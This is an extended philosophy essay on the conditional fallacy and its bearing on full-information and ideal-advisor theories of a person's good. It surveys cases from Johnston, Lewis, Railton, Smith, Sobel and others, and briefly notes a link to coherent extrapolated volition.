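# The conditional fallacy and idealized-desire accounts of value

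## Shope's objection to defining things by what would happen

The conditional fallacy is a mistake in definition that Robert Shope named in his 1978 *Journal of Philosophy* article "The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy". Philosophers often explain what a thing is like now by what it would do in other circumstances. Shope objected that moving the thing into those circumstances can change the feature they set out to define. This is a serious objection to full-information theories of value, which define a person's good as what that person would want if they knew everything relevant, because learning all of that would change almost anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what goals to give an AI, relies on the same kind of definition.

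Most people reach for such a definition sooner or later. A lump of sugar sitting dry in its bowl is soluble, although nothing is happening to it, and the natural way to say what its solubility amounts to is that it would dissolve if you put it in water. Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006), in *The conditional fallacy*, start from that lump of sugar and from a sleeper who knows French, which is to say someone who would respond suitably if you spoke French to them. (The sleeper already hints at trouble. Speak French to them and, unless it wakes them, they won't answer.)

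The general form, which this field calls a counterfactual analysis, is:

x is F if and only if (if x were in C, x would be G).

For the sugar, F is being soluble, C is being in water and G is dissolving. The phrase "if and only if" requires the two sides of the definition to be true in exactly the same cases, so a single case where one is true and the other false refutes it. Jussi Suikkanen, in *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* (2014), adds "and just because" to the formula, since those who offer such accounts usually want the conditional to explain why x is F as well as to be true in the same cases.

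### How the imagined change interferes

The mistake takes two forms. In one, putting x in C changes whether x is F. In the other, putting x in C produces or prevents G for reasons unrelated to whether x was F. Shope looked for the mistake in the work of his contemporaries, including Roderick Firth, Keith Lehrer and John Rawls, and their theories show how easy it is to make.

Firth's ideal-observer theory, from 1952, defines ethical words by how a fully informed, impartial observer would react. Suppose that nobody outside a certain prison knows what goes on in it, and that this ignorance is itself bad. To apply the definition, we imagine that a fully informed observer exists. But then somebody outside does know, so imagining the observer removes the bad thing the observer was supposed to judge. A defender can sensibly reply that the observer should judge our world rather than the one the observer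 lives in, but this changes the definition.

Lehrer's 1974 theory of knowledge tests a person's beliefs partly by whether the person would keep them as an impartial and disinterested seeker of truth. A juror might have excellent evidence that she is biased. If she became impartial, she would drop the belief that she is biased, because it would no longer be true. Her belief therefore fails the test, even though her present evidence for it is just as good as before. The problem here is with her response, since she gives up the belief as a side effect of the test, regardless of how well she had supported it. Some cases fit either form of the fallacy, and it matters little how they are classified, but a repair that deals with one form may not fix the other.

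Shope pressed the objection against ideal-observer theories generally and against Rawls's definition of "good". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls tied a person's good to the plan of life they would choose with full deliberative rationality, roughly with the relevant facts in view and no errors of reasoning. But someone who is hopeless with money, for example, may be better off letting a trustee manage it. If they were fully rational, they would no longer be hopeless with money and would not need a trustee. If the plan is simply the one they would choose for themselves in that state, it leaves out something that is good for them as they are.

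The same problem arises for theories that are not about desire or individual welfare. Suikkanen finds it in Nicholas Southwood's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if we would agree to live by a code forbidding it, supposing we were all perfectly rational in deliberating together. Perfect deliberators never settle disagreements by coercion, and they know that none of them will. They would therefore not need a rule against coercion, and Suikkanen points out that they would even have a small reason to omit one, because every extra rule makes a code harder to teach and absorb. The theory therefore seems to imply that coercion is not wrong, even though it is opposed to coercion in spirit. Southwood later credited Suikkanen with raising the problem and moved to a contractualism modelled on advice.

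### The chameleon and the sorcerer

The case that philosophers cite most often is Mark Johnston's, from 1992. The definition under test is that a thing is red if and only if it would look red to normal observers who looked at it in standard conditions. Johnston imagined a shy chameleon that sits on a leaf, green, with nobody about. Whenever people look at it, it blushes red. While it sits there alone:

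- Left side, "the chameleon is red": false.
- Right side, "if normal observers looked at it in standard conditions, it would look red to them": true.

The definition counts a green animal as red. The matching definition of "green" counts the same animal as not green. Its left side is true, since the animal is green, but its right side is false, since nobody who looked would see green.

No such chameleon exists, but the example only needs to be possible, because the definition was meant as an account of what redness is, not a rule of thumb for finding red things. The definition seemed right to begin with because looking at a thing rarely changes its colour. Learning a lot of new information is much more likely to change what people want and what they have reason to do, so counterexamples to similar definitions of those are harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

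A second family of cases concerns dispositions, such as fragility or solubility, which consist in being ready to respond in a certain way. In a 1994 paper whose argument had already circulated for years, C. B. Martin described a machine connected to a live wire that makes the wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if you touched it. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), accepted that this refutes the simple analysis and tried to block ways around the refutation. A finkish disposition is one that would vanish if tested.

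One objection to this case concerns timing. If the touch removes the disposition instantly, the case involves a strange kind of causation, and perhaps we shouldn't trust our judgements about it. If the removal takes a moment, the stimulus and the disposition are both present for that moment, and the response ought to follow. Lewis answered that responses take time too. Cracks have to spread and charge has to build up, so whatever removes the disposition need only interrupt the process before it finishes. On this reading, Martin's machine works like a fast circuit breaker, stopping the current before enough flows to electrocute anyone.

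Another way to resist is to say that the wire-and-machine, or a glass with some built-in protection, isn't really disposed to respond at all, since it is also disposed to lose the supposed disposition. Lewis invented the sorcerer to meet this. A sorcerer takes a liking to a fragile glass, identical to all the other glasses from the same production line. He does nothing to it. He only watches, resolved that if anyone ever strikes it he will instantly cast a spell that makes it tough and stops it breaking. Before anyone strikes:

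- Left side, "the glass is fragile": true.
- Right side, "if someone struck the glass, it would break": false.

Lewis took the left side, that the glass is fragile, to be true because the glass is an exact duplicate, inside, of glasses that are plainly fragile. He assumed that things alike inside, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions, and the protection comes from the sorcerer rather than the glass. The argument is most open to attack at this assumption. Lewis conceded that the simple analysis is also somewhat plausible, but he found it less plausible than the assumption. He supported the assumption with the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who has a very large brother. It is dangerous to bother Willie, but nobody would say that the danger comes from a disposition of Willie's.

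The mismatch is reversed if the glass is tough and the sorcerer intends to make it fragile the moment someone strikes it, early enough for the blow to break it. Then "the glass is fragile" is false, but "it would break if someone struck it" is true. *Minkish dispositions*, a paper in *Synthese*, disputes part of the usual lesson. It separates ordinary descriptions such as "the wire is live" from the technical formula "x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s", and argues that finkish cases do not refute the counterfactual as an account of the technical formula. That may well be right, but theories of value were meant to explain "good", which is an ordinary word like "live" and "fragile".

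### Lewis's repair

Lewis revised the counterfactual analysis rather than abandoning it. He reasoned that a fragile glass has some property B, the causal basis of its fragility, that would combine with a blow to cause breaking. The sorcerer's glass has B now, and the spell would remove it. So the analysis should be about what would happen if someone struck the glass and it kept B. In outline, x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x now has some intrinsic property B (a property that belongs to x itself and not to its surroundings) such that, if x met s and kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together cause x to give r.

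This gives the right answer in both sorcerer cases. The protected glass is fragile because it has B and would break if it kept B through the blow. The tough glass does not yet have such a property, so it is not fragile.

Suppose a glass would break only if it had two properties together, and that it has one of them and would gain the other on being struck. The property it already has would be part of the cause of the breaking, so the formula would wrongly count the glass as fragile. Lewis therefore added a clause requiring B to be everything that x itself contributes to causing the response.

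Lewis showed that holding the whole inner character of the glass fixed, which might seem simpler, holds far too much fixed. A glass whose inner character stays exactly the same through a blow does not bend, compress or vibrate, and so it does not break.

The repaired analysis still has trouble when C produces or blocks the response by another route. A poison taken with its antidote keeps the property that makes it poisonous but kills nobody. Philosophers say that the antidote masks the disposition. In the opposite case, which Lewis borrowed from Daniel Nolan, a "Hater of Styrofoam" hears somebody strike a styrofoam dish and comes to tear it apart, so the dish breaks without being fragile in the usual sense. Lewis thought that such cases call for more careful wording of the stimulus or the response ("if someone swallows it without its antidote") and show nothing about dispositions in general.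 Eline Busck Gundersen examined a range of defences against masks and mimics and concluded that none rescues his analysis, because some fail and the others threaten to make his amendments redundant.

The repair works reasonably well for colours. *Response-dependence and Conditional Fallacy Problems* discusses Johnston's proposal to define colour directly in terms of dispositions, so that being red is being disposed to look red. Lewis's treatment can then be applied to the chameleon. If we keep its present skin fixed while observers look, it looks green.

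A person's good is a harder case, because it isn't obvious what should play the part of B. If we hold all the person's present desires fixed while we add the information, the information can't correct any of them, which defeats the purpose of the theory. Similarly, a glass can't break if its whole inner character is held fixed. If we hold only some desires fixed and let others change, we need to know which desires the person's good rests on, and that is the question the theory was supposed to answer.

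### Wright's repair

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright replaced the schema with a more cautious one, which he called a provisional equation. Suikkanen renders it as follows: if C obtains, then x would be F if and only if x would be G. The condition C now applies to the whole equivalence, whereas in the original schema it applied only to the right side.

The chameleon is not a counterexample to the provisional equation. When people look at it in good light, it is red and looks red, so the two sides of the equation agree. When it is alone on its leaf, C does not obtain, so the equation is true whatever colour the animal is. Wright avoids the counterexample by no longer offering an account of unobserved cases. This loss matters less for him than it would for others, since he wanted the equations for testing whether our best judgements about a subject help to settle the facts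 or merely track them, and that purpose may not require a definition.

Someone who wants a definition could try to settle the cases left undecided by adding a premise that coming to be in C doesn't change x's colour. The way a tomato looks in daylight would then settle what colour it was in the dark cupboard. The premise is true of tomatoes and false of the chameleon, which is the right result. But it uses the notion of a thing's colour when nobody is looking, which the definition was meant to supply.

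A provisional equation for a person's good would cover almost no actual cases. It would apply only to people who are fully informed and free of every error of reasoning, and nobody has ever been in that condition. A provisional equation for colour covers many cases directly, because things are in good light much of the time.

### How far the fallacy reaches

A short argument shows why such cases keep turning up whichever F, C and G a philosopher picks. Suppose the schema is a correct definition, and so holds in imagined situations as well as in the actual one. Consider the nearest situation in which x is in C. There x is already in C, so what x *would* do if it were in C is just what it does. By the definition, then, x is F in that situation if and only if x is G in it. But whether x is G in that situation is also what settles, back here, whether the conditional is true, and so whether x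 is F here. It follows that x is F here if and only if x is F there:

x is F if and only if (if x were in C, x would be F).

G no longer appears. On this reasoning, a counterfactual analysis can be correct only if putting x in C never changes whether x is F. The simplest full-information theory can therefore be correct only if becoming fully informed never changes what is good for a person.

One questionable step is the claim that when x is already in C, what it would do in C is just what it does. This relies on strong centering, the principle that if the "if" part of a conditional is already true, only the actual situation counts towards whether the conditional is true. Strong centering has odd results. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. The principle implies that it was true that the coin would land heads if tossed, but many people would say that it only might have.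 Dever and colleagues point to the rules of inference that go with strong centering as part of what drives the counterexamples. They hold that finkish cases can expose assumptions built into some of our reasoning with conditionals, and they reject others' conclusion that these cases supply a general recipe for refuting conditional analyses.

So a philosopher who gives up strong centering can reject the general proof's conclusion. But this doesn't resolve the case of the sorcerer's glass, because in the nearest situation where someone strikes the glass, the spell still keeps it from breaking. To count the glass as fragile, one would also have to read "would" as referring to more distant situations where nobody interferes, and then specify what counts as interference for each F. People largely agree about this for a glass, but it is much less clear which changes in a person who has just learned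 everything about their own life are interference and which are the improvement the theory requires.

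## The case for asking what the idealized self would advise

### Why idealize desire

Suppose you are thirsty and want to drink from a glass that you think contains water but actually contains bleach. If your good were simply whatever you want, drinking the bleach would be good for you. So anyone who thinks that a person's good depends on their desires needs a way to discount desires like this one. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, use the bleach example to introduce the usual remedy, which is to ask what you would want if you knew the facts. Bernard Williams (1980), in *Internal and External Reasons*, had earlier imagined a man about to mix petrol with tonic because he believes it is gin.

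In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he might do. Rawls's rational plan of life (1971) is a later version of this idea. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton asked what the informed person would want their uninformed self to want, rather than what the informed person would want.

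You could explain the bleach case without idealizing anybody, because you really want water and bleach won't satisfy that desire. Zhuang (2025) notes in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that some philosophers, including Eden Lin, argue that a theory of welfare doesn't need to idealize at all. But ignorance affects more than our choice of means. Williams pointed out that someone may want a change only because he has never properly imagined living with it, and may stop wanting it once he has.

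Full-information theorists could also drop desire and list the things that are good for everyone. They mostly resist this because they want a person's good to be something that could matter to that person. In another paper from 1986, Railton called the idea that someone's good might fail to engage them "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good."

### The cinema and the squash court

Let A be the person as they are, and A+ the same person with full information and no errors of reasoning. The simplest full-information theory is the example model, on which A should do what A+ would want to do in A+'s own situation.

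Muehlhauser and Williamson test the example model on A, who wants to see a film but doesn't know when it starts. Under this model, looking up the session times is good for A if and only if A would want to look them up if fully informed. The left side is true, since without the times A will probably turn up at the wrong moment. The right side is false, since A+, the fully informed version of A, already knows the times and has no wish to look them up. The definition fails because full information removes A's reason for looking up the times.

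A defender might answer that looking up the times is only a means to seeing the film, which A+ still wants to do. The theory could then apply only to things people want for their own sake, and count whatever leads to them as good too. This works for the cinema case but not in general. As Sobel (2001) points out in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, learning something can be good for a person in itself. But A+ never wants to learn anything, because A+ has nothing left to learn.

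The example model also counts things as good for A that aren't. Sobel borrows a case from James Griffin in which A+ has acquired a refined palate and values an expensive, complex wine that tastes to A just like cheap wine. If the taste is A+'s only reason for preferring the expensive wine, it is hard to see why A would be better off with it.

Copying A+ can lead a person to do harm. In 1975, Gary Watson described a squash player who suffers a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Michael Smith adapted the case in his 1995 paper "Internal Reasons". The player's fully rational self would be calm and would want to walk over and shake hands. On the example model, the actual player therefore has reason to do the same, but if he gets that close he will lose his temper and hit her. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper, concludes that if your better self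 can do things that you can't, it would be foolish to take him as an example and wiser to ask him what you should do, given your hang-ups.

### Advice instead of example

Railton had already proposed asking the idealized self for advice. His idealized self, A+, is a person A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. We ask A+ "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want", or to seek, if he were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie-Plus isn't dehydrated himself and needs nothing to drink.

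Railton was defining a person's good, and Smith gave a parallel account of reasons for action. Smith distinguished the evaluated situation, which an agent A is actually in, from the evaluating situation, in which A is fully rational. On his account, A has reason to do whatever A's fully rational self, in the evaluating situation, would want A to do in the evaluated situation. Smith (2004) calls this the advice model in *Ethics and the A Priori*.

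Smith holds that ideally rational people would all converge on the same desires, and that if they wouldn't, there are no reasons of this kind. Railton, by contrast, allows that different things may be good in themselves for different people. Overton saw no obvious reason why some of a person's arbitrary desires couldn't survive rational reflection. The repair works whether or not desires converge, since it only requires separating the two situations.

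On the advice model, A+ still knows the cinema times and has no wish to look them up. But this no longer makes the right side of the definition false, because the right side now concerns what A+ wants A to do, and A doesn't know the times. A+ might prefer A simply to turn up at 7.40, but A could manage that only by luck, so A+ has good grounds for wanting A to check. In the squash case, A+ could still shake hands safely, but A can't, so A+ wants A to leave the court and calm down. As Suikkanen explains, making the agent rational in the evaluating situation cannot affect the situation under evaluation.

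The same change blocks the general proof against counterfactual analyses, which needed a single fact about the imagined situation to determine whether x is F both in that situation and in the actual one. On the example model, whether A+ wants to look up the times is such a fact, because it determines both whether doing so is good for A and whether it is good for A+. On the advice model, what is good for A depends on what A+ wants for A, and what is good for A+ depends on what A+ wants for A+, and these can differ.

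What A+ would want for A depends on what we count as part of A's situation. The squash player's temper has to count, or A+ would want him to shake hands. But if A's wish to drink from the glass counted as something A+ must respect, A+ could not correct it. Lewis's repair had the same problem when applied to people.

Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, offers a way to decide which desires the advisor should correct. Some desires rest on others by way of reasoning. If I want to take the number 5 bus because I want to go to the beach and think the number 5 goes there, my desire for the bus should disappear once I learn that it goes elsewhere. Tubert's advisor corrects desires of this sort but takes as given the person's abilities and basic desires, which rest on no other desire. The advisor therefore removes the desire to drink from the glass but keeps the thirst. This rule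 is clear and handles the bleach case very well, but it also requires the advisor to work with a basic desire even if fuller knowledge would have removed it. Correcting such desires was part of the reason for idealizing.

Some readers will feel that the squash player has a reason to shake hands whether or not he can manage it. Tubert replies that advice has to be limited to what a person can do, since nobody would advise a friend to spread her wings and fly to work. That seems right about advice, but it oddly implies that a bad enough temper can remove a reason to be courteous.

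Railton thought that the wishes of A+ indicate what is good for A but don't make it good. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, which Lonnie-Plus's wishes reflect. Sobel compares this to Groundhog Day, when Americans treat a groundhog's retreat into its hole as a sign of six more weeks of winter, not as the cause. If A+ is only an indicator, then interference from the idealization is what Railton called a measurement problem, like the tendency of surveys to alter the preferences they sample. He thought such problems called for caution but did not justify scepticism about a person's interests. Even so, an indicator that is sometimes wrong can't supply a correct "if and only if" account of what is good for A.

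### Reasons that full information would destroy

On the advice model, A will often have reasons that A+ lacks. Sobel calls these reasons fragile. A's reason to look up the session times is one example, and Sobel suspects that there are many others, because turning anybody into A+ requires such extreme changes.

Sobel's own example is a food with a singular taste. People who have tried it are glad they did but don't want to try it again. A has never tasted it and has reason to. A+, A's idealized self, knows the taste and would recommend it to A, but has no reason to eat more of it. Sobel adds that a reason is superfragile if nobody could have it and be moved by it at the same time, and he thinks the reason to try the singular taste might be superfragile.

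He used these cases against Williams's internalism about reasons. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach the conclusion to do it by sound deliberation from the motivations they already have. He illustrated the view with Owen Wingrave, a character in Henry James who comes from a line of soldiers and hates everything about military life. Owen's family insists that there is a reason for him to enlist. If sound deliberation from Owen's existing motivations could not lead him to enlist, then on Williams's view he has no such reason. Part of Williams's argument was that people must be able to act on their reasons, so a reason has to be something that could explain what a person did.

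Sobel objected that, on the advice model, no single version of A need both have the reason and be moved by it, because A may be unable to appreciate the reason he has, and A+, who does appreciate it, no longer has it. He concluded that people who think our reasons come from our desires should adopt the advice model and give up Williams's internalism.

Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, agrees that the example model commits the fallacy but denies that fragile reasons refute Williams. Suppose a man's ignorance of some subject gives him a reason to go to the library. Full information would remove that reason, but he can notice his ignorance while he still has it and go to the library because of it. Similarly, A has a reason to try the food because it has a singular taste he has never experienced. He can learn this without tasting anything,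 and it could then move him to try the food while he still has the reason.

Her reply about superfragile reasons is a point of logic. Let P be "A has the reason" and Q be "A, deliberating soundly from A's actual motivations, is moved by it", and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". Then:

- Williams's claim is P → ◇Q.
- Sobel's claim about a superfragile reason is ¬◇(P ∧ Q).

A person can have a reason now even if they could be moved by it only in another possible situation, where they no longer have it. Williams requires only that such a situation be possible. Similarly, someone who is sitting could have been standing, although they could not have done both at once.

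The reply succeeds against Sobel's argument as he stated it. It also shows that Williams demanded much less of the idealized person. The man who goes to the library has to know that he is ignorant, but not what is in the books. Robertson wonders in a footnote why even an ideal advisor should need to know everything, when knowing what is relevant might be enough.

### Idealizing less

If the trouble comes from making A know everything, one repair is to give A less information and do without an advisor. Williams already leaned this way, since he thought that an unknown fact gives a person a reason only if its bearing on their action is "fairly close and immediate", though he left open how close. In a 2000 paper, Mark van Roojen defended a less idealized account with examples that, Robertson reports, count against full idealization but not against the modest kind. In Robertson's wording of Williams's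 view, A has a reason to do something only if, were A relevantly informed and rational, A could reach the conclusion to do it from the motivations A already has.

This works for the cinema if A learns that the times are easy to find and that guessing would probably mean missing the start, because A then wants to look them up. But the start time is surely a relevant fact too, and if A learns it, the original problem returns. So the repair needs a reason for leaving out the start time other than that including it gives the wrong answer.

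The squash player is a harder case. If he can think straight while he is furious, he will conclude that he should leave. But his fury may stop him from thinking straight. If so, we can only imagine him deliberating soundly by imagining him calm, and a calm man can safely walk over. Tubert keeps the advisor for this reason. We can't sensibly pick someone out as a sound deliberator and then ask what that person would do when not deliberating soundly.

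Robertson's own test case, which she admits is contrived, is about Emma, whose brain is so configured that she cannot deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who takes it when they can already deliberate soundly in even a single case. Emma, as she is, seems to have an excellent reason to take the pill. To apply the modest test, we imagine her deliberating soundly about this one choice and ask whether she would be moved to take it. She would not, because the pill would then cause her eternal pain.

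Idealizing still less can't help, because the smallest amount of sound deliberation is enough to make the pill harmful. On the advice model the case is easy. Emma's idealized self would never swallow the pill, but she would want the actual Emma to swallow it. (Tubert's version may be less secure here. Her advisor gives only advice that rests on considerations the person can recognize and respond to, and it is unclear how much Emma can recognize.)

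Robertson was not yet certain that the case refutes Williams. Williams could deny that Emma has a reason to take the pill while admitting that she needs it. He was willing to say, similarly, that a person who has no interest in getting what he needs, and could not acquire one by deliberating, has no reason in the internal sense to pursue it. This position is possible about reasons but much less plausible about a person's good, because the cure would be good for Emma whatever we say about her reasons.

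## The case that the idealized self is still the wrong judge

The advice model handles Emma and the squash player because A+'s own circumstances should make no difference to what A+ wants for A. The philosopher Richard Chappell reported a case in which they do make a difference in his blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). He had heard it in a class from someone called Dave.

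Suppose A wants above all never to decline mentally, and wants to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was. Many people have a milder wish of this kind about Alzheimer's disease. Let A's intelligence score be 100 and A+'s be 1,000.

1. A wants to die if he ever falls below his own past level, which is 100.
2. A still has this wish when he becomes A+. He has it for its own sake, and nothing in Railton's idealization need remove it.
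3. A+ would express the wish in the same words, "I never want to be stupider than I was", but the level he has in mind is now 1,000.
4. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's condition. That would be a fall from 1,000 to 100, so A+ would want to die.
5. On Railton's definition, death is therefore good for A, who hasn't declined at all.

The mistake happens at the third step. "I am hungry" means the same thing whoever says it, but what a speaker claims by saying it depends on who the speaker is. A's wish works the same way. A+ keeps the wording of the wish, but those words set a different standard for A+ than for A.

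This is a true instance of the conditional fallacy. A+ wishes for A's death only because of the change from A to A+, not because of anything bad in A's life.

### Two ways to fix the degeneration case

Chappell credits both repairs to Liz Harman, though he wasn't sure how much of the second was his own reconstruction. The first uses A's situation to determine the content of the wish. A+ then wants only not to be stupider than A, and he wouldn't be if he were in A's condition. This gives the right answer, but it works only for wishes that A already has. Suppose A never cared about mental decline, and A+ comes to dread it only after enjoying his new powers. Then there is no earlier wish to take the content from.

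Whether that can happen depends on whether A+ may acquire new ultimate desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Chappell thought A+ could not, because better reasoning about means can't produce new ends. A commenter on the post replied that learning so much would probably change anybody's ultimate desires, and Chappell said Railton had told him much the same. Chappell worried that such changes could be mere accidents of psychology. If learning all the facts about snails happened to make us want to count blades of grass, it would be odd to conclude that counting grass was good for us.

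The second repair, which Chappell preferred, has A+ suppose that he is A, and always has been, and ask what he wants on that supposition, rather than what he would want if he were to become A. The difference resembles that between "If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did", which is plainly true, and "If Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, someone else would have", which probably isn't. If A+ supposes that he has always been A, then on that supposition his intelligence has never been above 100, so he has lost nothing and might even decide to take a logic course.

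A commenter objected that A's condition includes not being A+, so A+ can't use his superior knowledge while supposing that he is A. Chappell answered that A+ can treat what he knows as facts about the world without treating it as knowledge he has. He can think a subject is fascinating, suppose he has never heard of it, and conclude that he should take a course in it. Children do something similar when they pretend.

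The repair seems free of contradiction, and it also covers the case where the dread of decline is new.

But A+ still has to decide how much of A to take on. If he supposes that he has A's false beliefs as well as A's history, he will want to drink the bleach.

Smith's version of the advice model may avoid the case without repair. In his version, the situation being evaluated includes A's past, which contains no decline. The problem comes from reading Railton's phrase "were he to find himself" as describing a decline from one state to another.

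### Tying the advice to the person advised

Steven Arkonovich argues that advisor accounts are generally prone to an error closely related to the conditional fallacy. His main aim is to defend deliberative accounts of reasons, such as Williams's. He argues that advisor accounts can avoid the error only by accepting the basic motivation for deliberative accounts, and that they therefore don't substantially depart from deliberative accounts or improve on them.

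The degeneration case makes this plausible. If some of A+'s wishes for A merely reflect A+'s own condition, a defender of the idealized account has to say which wishes count, and the natural choice is those that A could reach from A's own concerns. But Emma's case is a reason not to return fully to a deliberative account.

Kate Manne (2014) connected advice with the person who receives it in another way. On her account, a person has a reason to do something only if they would be somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with them. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, replied with the example of Ms. Introvert, who gets lonely without company but needs weeks to recover from any conversation. She is lonely now, and an old friend is in town, so she has an excellent reason to call. But if an ideal advisor talked it over with her first,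 that conversation would leave her wanting no more company, so Manne's account implies that she has no reason to call.

Manne had an answer for simpler cases, such as that of a man who wrongly thinks his glass contains gin. He has a reason to find out what is in it, but a full conversation with the advisor would leave him nothing to find out. Manne proposed stopping the conversation early, when the advisor has told him only that the drink isn't gin. As Hyun points out, this doesn't help Ms. Introvert if even the shortest chat exhausts her.

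Her case is a clear instance of the conditional fallacy, but it affects only accounts on which the advisor talks to A, and neither Railton's advisor, A+, nor Smith's ever does.

### What A+ should want for A

Because the advice model separates A+'s situation from A's, it needs some link between what A+ wants and what suits A. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton never supplies one. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, we learn about John's goals but nothing about the neighbour's good. A+ and A also have different goals. If A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and hard work for A, we would conclude that A+ was cruel, not that hard work was good for A.

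The obvious answer, that A+ should be benevolent, invites a charge of circularity, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, and "good for them" is the phrase the theory has to define. This charge is separate from the conditional fallacy, although the repair for the fallacy exposes the theory to it.

Shemmer tries four readings of Railton, using a man who is about to drink bitter lemonade that he takes for gin:

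- A+ wants A to lose the desire for the drink right now. But A would then undergo an unexplained change of mind, which A+ would rarely have good grounds to want.
- A+ wants A to lose the desire on the assumption that A knows everything A+ knows. This turns A into A+ and brings back the example model.
- A+ wants A to lose the desire on learning that A+ wants him to. This explains the change of mind but still gives A+ no standard for choosing what to want.
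- A+ wants for A only those desires that it would be rational for A to adopt on learning of A+'s wish.

Shemmer thinks that only the fourth reading gives a coherent and definite account. It also brings the theory closer to a deliberative one, much as we would expect from Arkonovich's argument. But Shemmer argues that this reading leaves out too much. Suppose A has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and A+ has tried vanilla and loves it. According to Shemmer, A+ can't justify recommending vanilla by the pleasure it would give, because a desire theory should explain pleasure rather than assume it. Nor can A+ appeal to his own preference, because A doesn't share it.

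This last step is weaker than the rest, because someone can hold a desire theory of a person's good and still treat enjoying a taste as an ordinary psychological fact. On that view, A+ can tell A that A would enjoy vanilla, and A would be sensible to try some.

A theory could instead state the missing standard explicitly. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), Mark Johnston tied value to what there is substantive reason to value, which involves more than reasoning correctly from existing desires. Such an account doesn't rely on A+'s psychology to produce suitable wishes, but it gives up explaining value by desire alone, which most full-information theorists hoped to do.

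### Sobel's four objections

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) attacked the idea of a fully informed judge, though he later favoured the advice model of reasons. Muehlhauser and Williamson divide his attack into four objections.

The first objection is that one person may have many idealized selves. A person's outlook changes over time, so the idealized version of A at twenty may disagree with the idealized version of A at sixty. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and combining their views requires a rule for weighing them. A theorist could claim that they would all agree, but would need to argue for it.

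Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, finds the same problem at a single moment. His character Greenie wants a happy, meaningful life and cares strongly about the environment. One idealized Greenie is a marine biologist and another is an eco-terrorist, and each is horrified by the other. Horne would let the actual Greenie choose which ideal self to follow. This respects her freedom, but it leaves the decision to the person whose ignorance was the reason for consulting an ideal self.

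The "too many voices" objection is separate from the conditional fallacy, since it would arise even if becoming A+ never changed what was good for A. One reply is to accept some indeterminacy. A commenter on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, suggested that if some idealized selves recommend one life and some another, neither life is better. This is plausible for two similar careers but less so for Greenie's options. Another reply, developed for CEV, is to let the different idealized selves vote.

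The next two objections concern how A+ could learn what different lives are like. Sobel argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another properly. His example, which he recalled in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), is a first kiss. Someone who has had one can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like.

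Sobel thought the most plausible way around this problem was amnesia. A+ lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and so on, then regains all the memories at the end. The second objection is that remembering a life from this later point of view may be very unlike living it, so A+ may still misjudge it. The third is that the process might drive A+ insane. We could stipulate that A+ stays sane, but perhaps anyone enough like A to judge on A's behalf would go insane.

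The memory objection is that full information may be impossible to get, which is a separate problem from the conditional fallacy. The madness objection is an instance of the fallacy, because a mad A+'s advice would come from the idealizing procedure and have nothing to do with A's good.

Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995 that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. Kurt Norlin, reviewing her article that year, explained the argument by contrasting a choice between ice creams with a choice between whole lives. Choosing peach over licorice doesn't change your tastes. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, and only a certain kind of person can fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both might have no settled personality from which to prefer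 one. Norlin replied that Rosati shows such an advisor to be very puzzling but not impossible.

Anton Tupa gave another reply in a 2006 dissertation that Gwern summarizes. He denied that a judge has to take up the point of view of each life, since knowing the facts about it could be enough. Gwern instead drops the requirement that the judge be infallible. That is reasonable if A+ is a way of finding out what is good for A. But if A+'s wishes make things good for A, as many full-information theorists believe, it is unclear what A+ could be mistaken about.

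In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker argues that, with certain provisos, you can't rationally deliberate about whether to do something while predicting that you will do it. An all-knowing being could therefore never deliberate. This objection is also separate from the conditional fallacy, and it seems most damaging to the example model, where A+ has to decide what to do himself.

Sobel's fourth objection is that A+ might think A would be better off dead. After living with perfect knowledge and reasoning, A+ may see A's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. A's life might still be good and look terrible only by comparison. This is the conditional fallacy again, because the low opinion of A's life comes from what happened to A+, as in the degeneration case. But here A need not have had any wish about decline beforehand, so fixing the content of A's wishes doesn't help.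 It might help more if A+ supposed that he had always been A, since on that supposition he has lost nothing.

Yudkowsky, commenting on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, traced the objection to a known bias. People tend to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. Judging everything this way from one's present position can produce circular preferences, so a consistent advisor would have to stop doing it. This is a good answer if the low opinion comes only from the contrast with A+'s own life, but it doesn't help if A+ has acquired higher standards.

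### Whether A has to listen

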